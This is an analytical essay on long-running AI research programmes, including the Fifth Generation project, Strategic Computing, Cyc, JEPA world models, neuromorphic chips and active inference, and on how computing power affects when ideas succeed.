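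Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, argued that economic impact was the wrong measure for basic research. Judged that way, he wrote, the project would count as a total failure because its economic impact was "probably close to zero", but he expected its long-run impact to be enormous. He also said the public had mistaken a broad vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, also argue that industrial competitiveness was never the goal.

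Shapiro (1992) had a record of the project's goals as he had understood them ten years earlier. They included original research that would raise Japan's prestige, which supports the project's defenders, but also hardware and software "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade", which does not support them. Industry did not adopt the machines because ordinary microprocessors were improving so quickly that special hardware for logic had little advantage. Bibel, Tärnlund and Shapiro all worked on logic-based computing, so they were well placed to judge the engineering but shared the project's main assumption. More than 30 years later, the enormous impact that Bibel expected has not appeared.

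In the United States, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out a plan for a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar initiative with a showpiece for each of three services: robotic vehicles for the Army, battle management software for the Navy, and a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force. DARPA had no central laboratory for this work, and by 1985 it was funding 92 projects at 60 institutions.

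Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, saw little point in naming applications in advance, because nobody could predict how the technology would develop. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, named them anyway, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, because Washington was unlikely to expand the agency's computing budget otherwise. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, add that Kahn saw the programme as a source of patronage for his professional community. The published goals were therefore written partly to win funding, and were a poor guide to what the researchers believed they could do.

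The Army's vehicle followed a test road at about walking pace in 1985, and DARPA dropped it before the end of the decade. Jacob Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office in 1987, thought expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to a narrow subject, were little more than clever programming, and he cut their funding sharply. DARPA then turned to high-performance computing, and Strategic Computing gradually ended without a formal verdict.

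Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, calls Strategic Computing's results mixed and suggests that many of its goals were premature. That fits the robotic vehicle, since five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a DARPA contest in 2005. But the winner relied heavily on machine learning, so its success supports the goal and not the hand-written rules of the 1980s. Strategic Computing also paid for chips, parallel computers and some of the early work on steering a van with a neural network, so it was only partly a bet on symbolic AI. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against that approach.

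### How Cyc was meant to work

Cyc is a much better test. Douglas Lenat started it at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and from 1995 ran it through his own company, Cycorp. He wanted to fix a weakness of expert systems, which broke down whenever a case fell outside their subject. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper from the project, describes a program that had many useful rules about skin diseases but lacked the fact that "Inanimate objects don't get diseases". Lenat liked to tell how such a program had diagnosed his rusty car with measles.

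His remedy was to write down what everybody knows and nobody bothers to publish, such as that people have to be awake to eat. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how a computer could use such knowledge. Suppose a user describes a person who sees their daughter take her first step, and asks whether that person is smiling. Six hand-written rules are enough to answer:

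1. People love their children.
2. A person's daughter is one of their children.
3. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Someone who sees an event knows who did it and what they did.
5. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
6. When something makes you happy, you smile.

Cyc stores each rule in logical notation. The first one is

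(∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)),

which means that a person x loves any y who is x's child. To answer the question, the program assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. Rules 1 and 2 imply that the person loves the daughter. Rules 3 and 4 imply that the person knows she has accomplished something significant. By rule 5 the person is happy, and by rule 6 the person is smiling, which contradicts the assumption. If the user asks why, Cyc can give the same chain of steps as its explanation.

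The rules are true only by default, because some parents do not love their children and some happy people do not smile. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result a strong argument instead of a proof, and accept that a long chain of usually true steps can end in an error. If an argument depends on 100 premises that each hold in 98 per cent of cases, with independent exceptions, all of them hold together only 13 per cent of the time. Cyc could not normally make this calculation, because its developers had given up numerical probabilities except where they had real statistics. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explains that the scheme became unmanageable because dozens of people were making up figures for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead gathers the arguments for and against an answer and ranks them by criteria such as which is more specific.

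Speed was a further problem. Lenat wanted a language that could express statements about what one person believes another person wants, and general reasoning in such a language is extremely slow. His team added specialised reasoners that take shortcuts. For example, one decides whether Austin is in the Milky Way by looking up a stored list of everything that contains Austin, instead of working through dozens of separate facts. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat disclosed that the team had quietly switched off the general reasoner about a decade earlier, after it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row that had reached it as a last resort.

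Lenat planned to "prime the pump" with about a million hand-written axioms, after which he expected Cyc to understand enough ordinary text to learn the rest by reading. He believed that people learn at the edge of what they already know, so a computer that knows almost nothing can learn almost nothing. One of his examples was the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics about words do not resolve such questions, but that the task is trivial for a system that already knows a few things about police and demonstrators.

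### Cyc's deadlines

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed to encode a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. They estimated that this would take about 150 person-years at a paragraph a day. They expected the number of new common-sense concepts needed to fall from dozens per article to about one for every ten articles. This original plan was unusually specific about failure. If they could not represent one example of each of the 400 kinds of article within a few years, it would be time to "rethink the entire project".

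The same plan included a possible explanation for failure. If Cyc did not improve the programs connected to it, the team might "not have passed the 'knee of the curve' yet". No result could rule out this explanation while the project was still growing.

Liu's *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary of the project, traces what Lenat said about its progress over four decades. The team soon shifted effort from the encyclopedia's contents to the knowledge readers need to understand it, and around 1990 it rewrote much of the system.

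| Date | Entries in Cyc | What Lenat expected or announced |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | About 1 million | Enough knowledge for Cyc to start learning by itself by 1995 |
| 1995 | About 1 million, in a new language | High hopes for learning from text in the next ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million by 2007, with help from the public |
| 2016 | More than 15 million | Cyc essentially done and ready for commercial work |
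| 2023 | Tens of millions | Language models might help Cyc to understand English |

In the 1995 article, Lenat recalled that learning from text was supposed to begin in the mid-1990s, once the team had entered about a million axioms. The team had now entered them, and he hoped for progress over the next ten years. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready after 31 years. But people were still checking every new axiom by hand in 2023. By Liu's count, the project had by then used about 2,000 person-years of labour and $200 million. The labour was 13 times the 1985 estimate, though the task was larger.

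### The defence of Cyc

Lenat died in 2023 without conceding. In his last paper, he and Gary Marcus argued that language models produce plausible statements that may be false, whereas Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact. They described a project with the Cleveland Clinic on links between genetic mutations and diseases. Many such links in the data were coincidences, so Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one. For example, a mutation might affect a nearby gene and change a protein, which several steps later interferes with bone and causes early osteoporosis. Such a chain also implied other effects, such as slightly raised vitamin D, that researchers could check for in patient records.

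Lenat and Marcus admitted that Cyc understood language less well than chatbots, and proposed combining the two. They had asked GPT-3 to translate an English question into Cyc's language. The translation at first amazed the Cyc team, but it contained serious mistakes, such as describing a date as touching a blue object. They still thought it might be easier for Cyc to repair such a translation than to start from the English alone. In 1995 Lenat had expected Cyc's common sense to make language understanding possible, but by 2023 he hoped a network trained on text would supply that understanding.

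Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later at Google, says in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that most people's lives have been touched by methods rooted in Cyc, such as ways of representing context and reasoning on a large scale. The CIA and Goldman Sachs were among Cycorp's clients, and according to Liu the company described itself as profitable and debt-free. But Liu argues that all the known commercial uses involve standard methods that ordinary software companies also sell, and that there is no evidence common sense gave Cyc an advantage. He also quotes anonymous former employees who recalled programmers hand-coding answers that Lenat believed Cyc had worked out from general principles. Those accounts are unverified, but they are consistent with the footnote about the general reasoner.

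### What delayed the verdicts

The time to judge the Fifth Generation's applications goal was 1992, when the planned ten years ended, and outsiders called the project a failure at about that time. The fixed end date made the project easier to judge, although follow-on work continued until 1995. An observer could have recognized by the late 1980s that Strategic Computing's showpieces had failed, but DARPA had no reason to announce a failure, and Roland and Shiman's history appeared only in 2002.

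Cyc missed its deadline in 1995 and the next one in 2005. Critics were calling it a failure in print by about 2015, and Liu's obituary for the project followed ten years later. Under a strict definition the bet is still unresolved, because its main supporter, Lenat, never agreed that he had lost. He could keep moving the date partly because outsiders had so little to check. Cyc never competed on public benchmarks, and Liu found no score for it even on the public sets of pronoun puzzles that Lenat often cited as a test of real understanding. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's lukewarm reception elsewhere may also be due to the system being closed. Marcus himself complained in 2015, with his colleague Ernest Davis, that it was very difficult for an outsider to determine what Cyc had accomplished.

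Useful by-products also delayed the verdicts. The Fifth Generation produced fast parallel machines, Strategic Computing advanced computer hardware, and Cyc helped hospitals and banks search their databases. Supporters could point to these achievements when someone asked about the original goal. As long as customers paid Cycorp, it could also keep asking for more time without having to convince a research funder.

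### Which claim failed

Cyc was a bet that people could write down enough common sense by hand for a computer to learn the rest by reading, and the bet failed. Lenat said in 1995 that a million axioms would be enough to start. His team eventually entered about 30 times as many, and Cyc still could not learn from ordinary text. That some larger number would be enough is a new claim, and no evidence supports it.

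Lenat's belief that statistics could not resolve his pronoun examples also proved wrong. Language models handle such sentences routinely after training to predict text, with no hand-written rules about police or demonstrators. Their success was stronger evidence against Cyc than its missed deadlines, because it showed that a computer could learn the necessary knowledge from text. Lenat was still right that understanding language takes an enormous amount of knowledge about the world, and Wolfram (2023) agrees with him in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*.

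Explicit logic is still useful despite these failures. Lean, a proof checker that began at Microsoft Research in 2013, is symbolic AI in a quite traditional sense. A person or machine writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and derive 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), with each step justified. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reported in November 2026 that about 45 per cent of the mathematics papers OpenAI had released the previous month came with proof code that a computer could check.

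Like Cyc, Lean depends on a large body of hand-written knowledge, in its case a shared library of well over 100,000 theorems built by volunteers. Mathematics suits this method because its definitions are exact and its theorems have no exceptions, so a proof with a thousand steps is as reliable as one with ten. The volunteers also find out at once whether an entry is correct, whereas Cyc's staff had to decide for themselves whether "people love their children" was true enough.

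Lean does not have to find the proofs either. In the new AI-written mathematics, a neural network proposes the steps and Lean accepts or rejects them. Lenat and Marcus wanted a similar partnership for everyday reasoning, and some researchers still do. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc persists in AI. Cyc's failure does not settle whether a reliable general system needs such a component. Lean also guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone translates the original problem into Lean incorrectly, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

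## Directions pursued for decades and still undecided

A direction is undecided if people still work on it and their results could yet prove them right or wrong. It is abandoned if researchers left it before anyone settled whether it could work. Widrow's group abandoned multilayer networks in the 1960s because it could not train them, but the idea later succeeded, so abandonment is weak evidence against an idea. Lenat's decades of work on Cyc suggest that persistence is also weak evidence for one. Five long-running directions still have active supporters: world models, spiking networks, Jeff Hawkins's theory of the cortex, active inference, and hybrids of neural and symbolic methods.

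### World models and joint-embedding prediction

A world model predicts what will happen next, usually after a given action, so that an AI system can compare actions before it takes one. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of reality. LeCun, the best-known advocate of world models in AI, claims that language models will never reach human-level intelligence and that a system should predict an abstract description of the future instead of its pixels. Either claim could be false even if the other is true.

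LeCun explained the second claim to Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, with the example of a pen balanced on a hand. People can predict that the pen will fall, but not in which direction, or what every pixel of the next video frame will be. A model trained to predict pixels therefore uses much of its resources on unpredictable details. LeCun said he had worked on the problem for over 15 years, "essentially failing the first 10 years" because he was predicting pixels. In 2017 he considered the millions of bits in video frames an advantage, but he now regards many of them as noise.

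In 2022 he set out an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each video frame into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses the current list and the robot's next action to estimate the next list. Training reduces the gap between that estimate and the encoder's output for the real next frame. The gap would also vanish if the encoder produced the same numbers for every frame, but those numbers would be useless. Researchers call this collapse, and they prevent it by freezing an encoder that is already trained or by penalising outputs with too little variety. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) removed the penalty from an earlier small model and could then recover no information about the scene from its numbers.

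To plan, a person supplies a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into z_g. A program then searches for the actions a that minimise

‖ẑ(a) − z_g‖₁,

where ẑ(a) is the predicted final state and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the goal is (3, 1). If one action is predicted to lead to (2, 1) and another to (3, 4), the distances are 1 and 3, so the robot takes the first. Predicting short lists of numbers is also cheaper than drawing pictures. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), one JEPA model needs about 16 seconds to plan an action, compared with about 4 minutes for planning with generated pixels.

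LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. He said in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* that the company had turned to catching up on language models, and that the uses he had in mind, such as running factories and power plants, did not suit its business. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that his new company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. AMI had about a dozen employees at the time, according to TechBriefly (2026). Outsiders still have little to judge AMI by. Begeek's *World models* (2026) notes that companies in this field say almost nothing about their products, and that even some partners and suppliers do not know what they are planning.

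The strongest evidence for JEPA in 2026 came from the laboratory LeCun had left. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They fitted a scaling law to the models of up to 2 billion weights,

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C),

where L is the prediction error, C is compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula predicted the errors of the two larger models to within about 0.001, when the errors themselves were around 0.2. Abilities in simulation also arrived in a consistent order. Models could move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ operations of training, but none could push an object towards a target until about 10²².

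An early failure in the same project could easily have misled a critic. When the robot had to reach around an obstacle, small models often beat large ones. The group had trained the models to predict only two steps ahead from their own output, but planning required more. After the group extended this to ten steps in the last phase of training, larger training runs gave steadily better results.

The group also tested its models on a real robot arm and compared them with two models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The table gives success rates.

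| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because a picture and a sentence specify a goal differently and the models had different training. The text-driven models may have failed at lifting because their training examples rarely used the word "lift", but they were clearly better at the hardest task.

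Fu and colleagues gave all their methods the same robot demonstrations, which makes the comparison fairer. In 90 trials across three tasks, their JEPA model succeeded 30 times, or 32 with a pretrained encoder. π₀.₅ succeeded 26 times, and Diffusion Policy, an established method with no world model, succeeded 35 times. These differences are too small to show which method is best. The trials also didn't test planning, JEPA's main claimed advantage, because the model generated movements directly. Planning did far better than an earlier JEPA method in the same study, but only in simulation.

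JEPA's record on intuitive physics is worse. LeCun said in July 2026 that AMI's models can already flag physically impossible events in video. On a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (2025), most models scored close to chance, including some that had looked promising on other tests. Only recent language models that also process images and video, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, did noticeably better. This is some evidence against both of LeCun's claims, although Gemini was not trained only on text.

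LeCun often bases his argument on how much a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each of roughly two million optic nerve fibres carries about a byte a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which he says is similar to the text used to train the largest language models. The comparison counts raw bytes, but by his own argument about the pen, much of what reaches the eye is unpredictable detail. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes a more direct check. Researchers trained a JEPA model on SAYCam, a set of videos from cameras on children's heads, and it scored 0.50 on a physics test where chance is 0.50 and people score 0.96. A JEPA model trained on more than 10,000 times as much video scored 0.52. A defender can answer that SAYCam's few hundred hours are a small part of a childhood, and that children also touch things,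 though the second point implies that watching may not be enough.

Supporters have a reasonable case for more time. RoboJEPA's largest training run used about 9.5 × 10²² operations, less than a third of what GPT-3 used in 2020, and built on an encoder that Meta had already trained. The 2022 proposal was also more ambitious than anything built since. According to *VJEPA* (2026), LeCun wanted a system to predict at several levels of detail and over several timescales, so that it could plan a trip without planning each muscle movement. Fu and colleagues still list such planning as future work. But the RoboJEPA group concluded that its models were close to the lowest error they could reach with their current data and training, so more compute alone may not help much.

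Critics also complain that the term "world model" is too vague to test. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 quotes, says it has come to stand for everything that current AI lacks. In *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026), Fei-Fei Li calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". Her company, World Labs, takes the approach that LeCun rejects. Its *Atlas* (2026) generates images, video and 3D scenes, and the company reports that it improves with more training compute. If models like Atlas end up controlling robots, LeCun will have been right about world models but wrong to reject generating pixels.

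His claim about language models has narrowed. At Davos in January 2025, according to a World Economic Forum transcript, he listed reasoning and complex planning among the things language models cannot do. By mid-2026 he accepted that they work well in coding and mathematics, arguing that reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. He may be right that those fields are different, but a critic can fairly ask what success would count as evidence against his claim if original mathematics does not.

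### Spiking networks and neuromorphic chips

Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, began building circuits modelled on nerve cells in the 1980s. The testable claim is that such chips can do useful tasks as well as ordinary chips while using much less energy. A spiking unit adds up its inputs over time, loses part of the total at each step, and sends a pulse only when the total passes a threshold. If it keeps 90 per cent of its total, receives 0.4 at each step and has a threshold of 1, the total goes 0.4, 0.76, 1.08, and the unit fires at the third step. The energy saving should come from the steps when it sends nothing. The threshold also produces the same zero gradient in training that held back the perceptron, so researchers usually substitute a smooth curve when they calculate gradients.

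Neuromorphic computing has always had sponsors. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, funded two large neuromorphic machines along with much other work. Intel built another, Hala Point, in 2024, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons.

Intel's own researchers reported in 2021 that ordinary deep networks gained little or nothing from running on the company's Loihi chip, while networks designed around feedback and the timing of spikes solved some problems with a small fraction of the usual time and energy. Advocates conclude that the field needs better algorithms, and that today's chips and software favour dense arithmetic. Critics see the strongest evidence for their view in IBM's chips. TrueNorth, from 2014, used spikes, but its successor, NorthPole, does not. IBM reported in 2023 that NorthPole classified 25 times as many images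 per unit of energy as a graphics chip made with comparable technology. Much of that gain came from keeping memory next to the processing units, which is also an idea from the brain, so that part of the neuromorphic bet looks sound even without spikes.

### Hawkins's theory of the cortex

Jeff Hawkins, who made his money from the Palm handheld computer, published a theory of the cortex in 2004 and founded Numenta in 2005 to develop it. He thinks the cortex consists of many thousands of similar columns, each of which learns its own models of whole objects. A column stores each feature it senses with its location on the object, such as a curved edge at the top of a cup. As the sensor moves, each column rules out objects that do not fit, and the columns vote on which of the remaining objects is being sensed. If the theory is right, a machine built this way will learn new objects from very few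 examples without forgetting old ones, which can be tested.

In 2016 Numenta reported that an earlier version of its method forecast New York taxi demand about as accurately as an LSTM. In 2025 a project that grew out of the company, with support from the Gates Foundation, tested a system called Monty on 77 simulated household objects. Monty learned them one after another with far less training than the deep networks it was compared with. Advocates say that Monty is the first full implementation of the theory and that it has received a tiny share of the effort spent on deep learning. Critics can answer that after 20 years the method has not outperformed its rivals on any task that other laboratories chose, and that researchers have long used deep networks for far harder problems than recognising 77 objects.

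### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in the mid-2000s that brains minimise a single quantity, the free energy,

F = Σ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)],

where o is what the agent observes, s is a possible hidden state of the world, q(s) is the probability the agent gives that state, and p(o, s) is the probability its model gives to the two together. F is low when the agent's beliefs explain what it observes. To act, the agent picks the plan with the lowest free energy expected in future, which favours plans that lead to preferred outcomes and plans that reduce uncertainty. Someone who has lost their keys will look in the likeliest drawer even though looking brings no reward in itself. Designers of reinforcement learning often have to add a bonus for such exploration.

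Advocates claim that AI agents built on Karl Friston's free energy principle learn from much less experience. Verses, a company that hired Friston as its chief scientist, published the best-known evidence in 2025. Its AXIOM system learned simple arcade games within 10,000 steps, generally faster than DreamerV3, a leading reinforcement learning system with a world model. Verses had designed the games itself, and AXIOM's built-in assumptions about objects suited them. Advocates regard scaling up as an engineering problem. Critics doubt that the principle adds anything, since a designer can express almost any behaviour as minimising free energy by choosing the right preferences. Friston has said that the principle cannot be falsified, only applied well or badly.

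### Neural and symbolic hybrids

Researchers were combining neural networks with written rules by about 1990. They claim that a hybrid will be more reliable than a network alone on tasks that need exact reasoning. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) is a clear success. A language model suggests a point or line to add to a diagram, a symbolic program derives everything that follows, and the two steps repeat until the proof is complete. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the previous best program.

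The strongest comparison came a year later, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores by writing proofs in ordinary English, with no symbolic program. Critics of hybrid systems concluded that neural networks no longer needed symbolic programs. Advocates such as Gary Marcus reply that leading models now often run code or use a proof checker, which makes them hybrids too. Both descriptions are accurate, and more results are unlikely to settle the argument because each side counts the same systems as evidence for its view.

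### What would count as success or refutation

The table's second and third columns give tests that follow from each claim, and the last column shows how far the claim's advocates have committed themselves.

| Direction | Would count for it | Would count against it | Refuting result named by advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models with JEPA | Robots that handle unfamiliar places by planning with a JEPA model | Language models or pixel generators doing so first | None. LeCun gave a date for a new architecture but no measure |
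| Spiking networks | Equal accuracy on a widely used task for far less energy | Chips without spikes making the same saving | None |
| Hawkins's theory | Faster learning than deep networks on an outside benchmark | Deep networks learning as quickly without forgetting | None |
| Active inference | Faster learning in games or robots chosen by others | Ordinary reinforcement learning matching it with the same built-in assumptions | None. Friston says the principle cannot be falsified |
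| Hybrids | Fewer errors than a network alone at equal cost | Networks alone matching hybrids on exact reasoning | None that both sides would apply to the same systems |

LeCun comes closest to a commitment. At Davos he said he expected a new kind of architecture within three to five years, or by 2030. In July 2026 he cited the absence of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars as evidence that language models are not enough. If someone builds a domestic robot around a language model, he will have trouble explaining it. He could still say that the robot contains a world model, and because he expects future systems to use language as an interface, both sides could claim to be right if a design combined a language model with a world model.

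These cases count against the general form of the eventual-test view. Researchers have tested individual systems in all five directions, often quickly and well, but a single result seldom obliges anyone to accept or abandon the direction. A working product would probably settle a bet in its favour. Without one, advocates can keep changing the method, and the RoboJEPA group's fix for its obstacle task shows that they are sometimes right to do so.

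Griffin's version, in which the only test of an idea is whether it eventually improves benchmark scores, is harder to refute, because a developer who wants a better model can ignore ideas that have not done so yet. But a funder choosing between directions needs to know whether those ideas ever will, and after 20 to 40 years benchmark results have not settled that for any of these five. Funding may run out before the question is settled. If AMI closed without a product, its investors would know how their bet turned out, but LeCun's claim would remain undecided, because anyone could continue the work with the RoboJEPA models and code that Meta has released.

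## Telling an early idea from a wrong one

Supporters of all five directions can ask for more time, whether or not they are right. One long-standing view is that available computing power largely determines when a sound idea can succeed. If so, supporters can estimate when their idea should succeed, and critics can hold them to that date.

### Forecasts based on computing power

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared AI with flight, which is very hard to achieve with a weak engine. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. He estimated that the human nervous system was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories. A million small computers at $1,000 each would supply that much power for $1 billion. He expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper in ten years, which would cut the cost to $1 million by 1986.

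That forecast failed, and he made a more careful estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). He started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his estimate of the power needed had risen a hundredfold since 1974.

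Moravec's forecast that AI would approach human ability in the 2020s now looks good, but he was only partly right about the reason. He thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. Instead, AI companies spent far more than that on computing. Cheap hardware also arrived early, but it didn't have the effect he expected. Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* reports that by about 2009 graphics chips offered roughly 2 trillion operations a second for $500. At that price, the 100 trillion operations a second in Moravec's estimate cost about $25,000, but nobody had a program that could use them to think like a person.

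Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, applied similar reasoning to the choice of methods. Researchers usually plan as if their computers will never get faster, so they build in human knowledge to improve results. This works at first, but progress then stalls and a method that can use more computing power overtakes theirs. In chess, programs based on human understanding of the game lost to programs based on deep search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a DARPA competition in the 1970s. Sutton concluded that researchers should prefer search and learning, which seem to keep improving as computing power grows.

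His examples all come from contests that general methods eventually won, so they do not show how often such methods fail. The advice also leaves a funder with many candidates, including support vector machines, which also learn from data but lost.

Faster hardware also helps some methods more than others. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks suit graphics chips because training them is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which these chips do quickly. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

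Hooker worries that this luck now works against newer ideas. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on graphics chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, an alternative to today's language models that is not suited to current chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence chip design, for example by writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available. But that remedy is slow, since Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. She also accepts that it is hard to find out whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

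An idea can also come too early for reasons unrelated to computing. In 1972 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature if scientists cannot connect it by simple logical steps to generally accepted knowledge. His main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 evidence that genes are made of DNA. Geneticists made little use of it for about eight years, partly because they thought DNA was too uniform to carry so much information. Under Stent's definition, a premature claim can also be false. He gave the example of reports that injections of brain material could transfer memories between animals, and those reports did not hold up. Neural networks in 1995 were early in a different sense, because they lacked computing power and data.

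### A simple waiting-time model

Suppose an experiment needs S times as much computing as researchers can afford, and the amount they can afford doubles every D years. The waiting time is

T = D × log₂ S.

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the shortfall. A thousandfold shortfall takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), or about 20 years if each doubling takes two years.

The answer depends heavily on D. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) reports that early studies found computer prices falling by 15 to 30 per cent a year, and more recent ones by 25 to 45 per cent. At 15 per cent, the computing a fixed budget can buy doubles every 4.3 years, so a thousandfold shortfall takes 43 years to close. At 45 per cent, the same shortfall takes 12 years to close.

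The model assumes that the budget and doubling time stay constant, that the size of the shortfall is known, that new chips suit the method, and that only computing is missing. The size of the shortfall is often the least certain of these. Moravec's estimate rose a hundredfold, which adds 13 years at a two-year doubling time.

The budget assumption failed badly in AI. Moravec (1998) reports in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that researchers used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million ones in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Budgets fell about as fast as prices, so AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990, as they had in the 1960s. Waiting for cheaper hardware doesn't give researchers more computing power if their budgets halve as often as prices do.

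In a debate published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked: if progress depends on the speed of a typical researcher's computer, why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest? In that model, a budget a thousand times larger removes a 20-year wait. Doing this would be worthwhile only if funders knew which researchers to keep.

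### Rerunning old networks on newer machines

Running an old method on a newer computer is a more direct way to test whether a lack of computing power was the obstacle. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained plain networks on MNIST using ordinary backpropagation and S-shaped units, with no pretraining. A graphics card made training about 40 times as fast. The last column gives the estimated time for each run without the card.

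| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error | Time with graphics card | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 0.49% | 23 hours | 39 days |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 0.46% | 44 hours | 74 days |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 0.41% | 67 hours | 111 days |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 0.35% | 115 hours | 191 days |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 0.44% | 108 hours | 180 days |

The best earlier error rate on MNIST was 0.39 per cent, from a more complicated method that used pretraining. Processors in the late 1990s, when MNIST was new, were at least 20 times slower than those of 2010, so the best run would have taken about ten years then. In the waiting-time model, a 40-fold speed-up corresponds to about 11 years of waiting.

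Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the four researchers, later gave most of the credit to computing power in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). Data also mattered, because the program used distortions from a 2003 study to alter the training images before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The result beat the old record by only four test images. It is more convincing as evidence that plain deep networks could be trained at all, which many researchers doubted.

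In 2022 Karpathy separated the causes more clearly by rebuilding a network that LeCun had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on a laptop in 2022. The original images were apparently lost, so Karpathy used MNIST digits shrunk to the same size. His copy got 82 of 2,007 test digits wrong, compared with 102 for LeCun's network.

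| Version | Test digits wrong | Estimated time on the 1989 workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 | 3 days |
| With later methods | 32 | 10 to 12 days |
| With 1989 methods and seven times as many images | 54 | 3 months |

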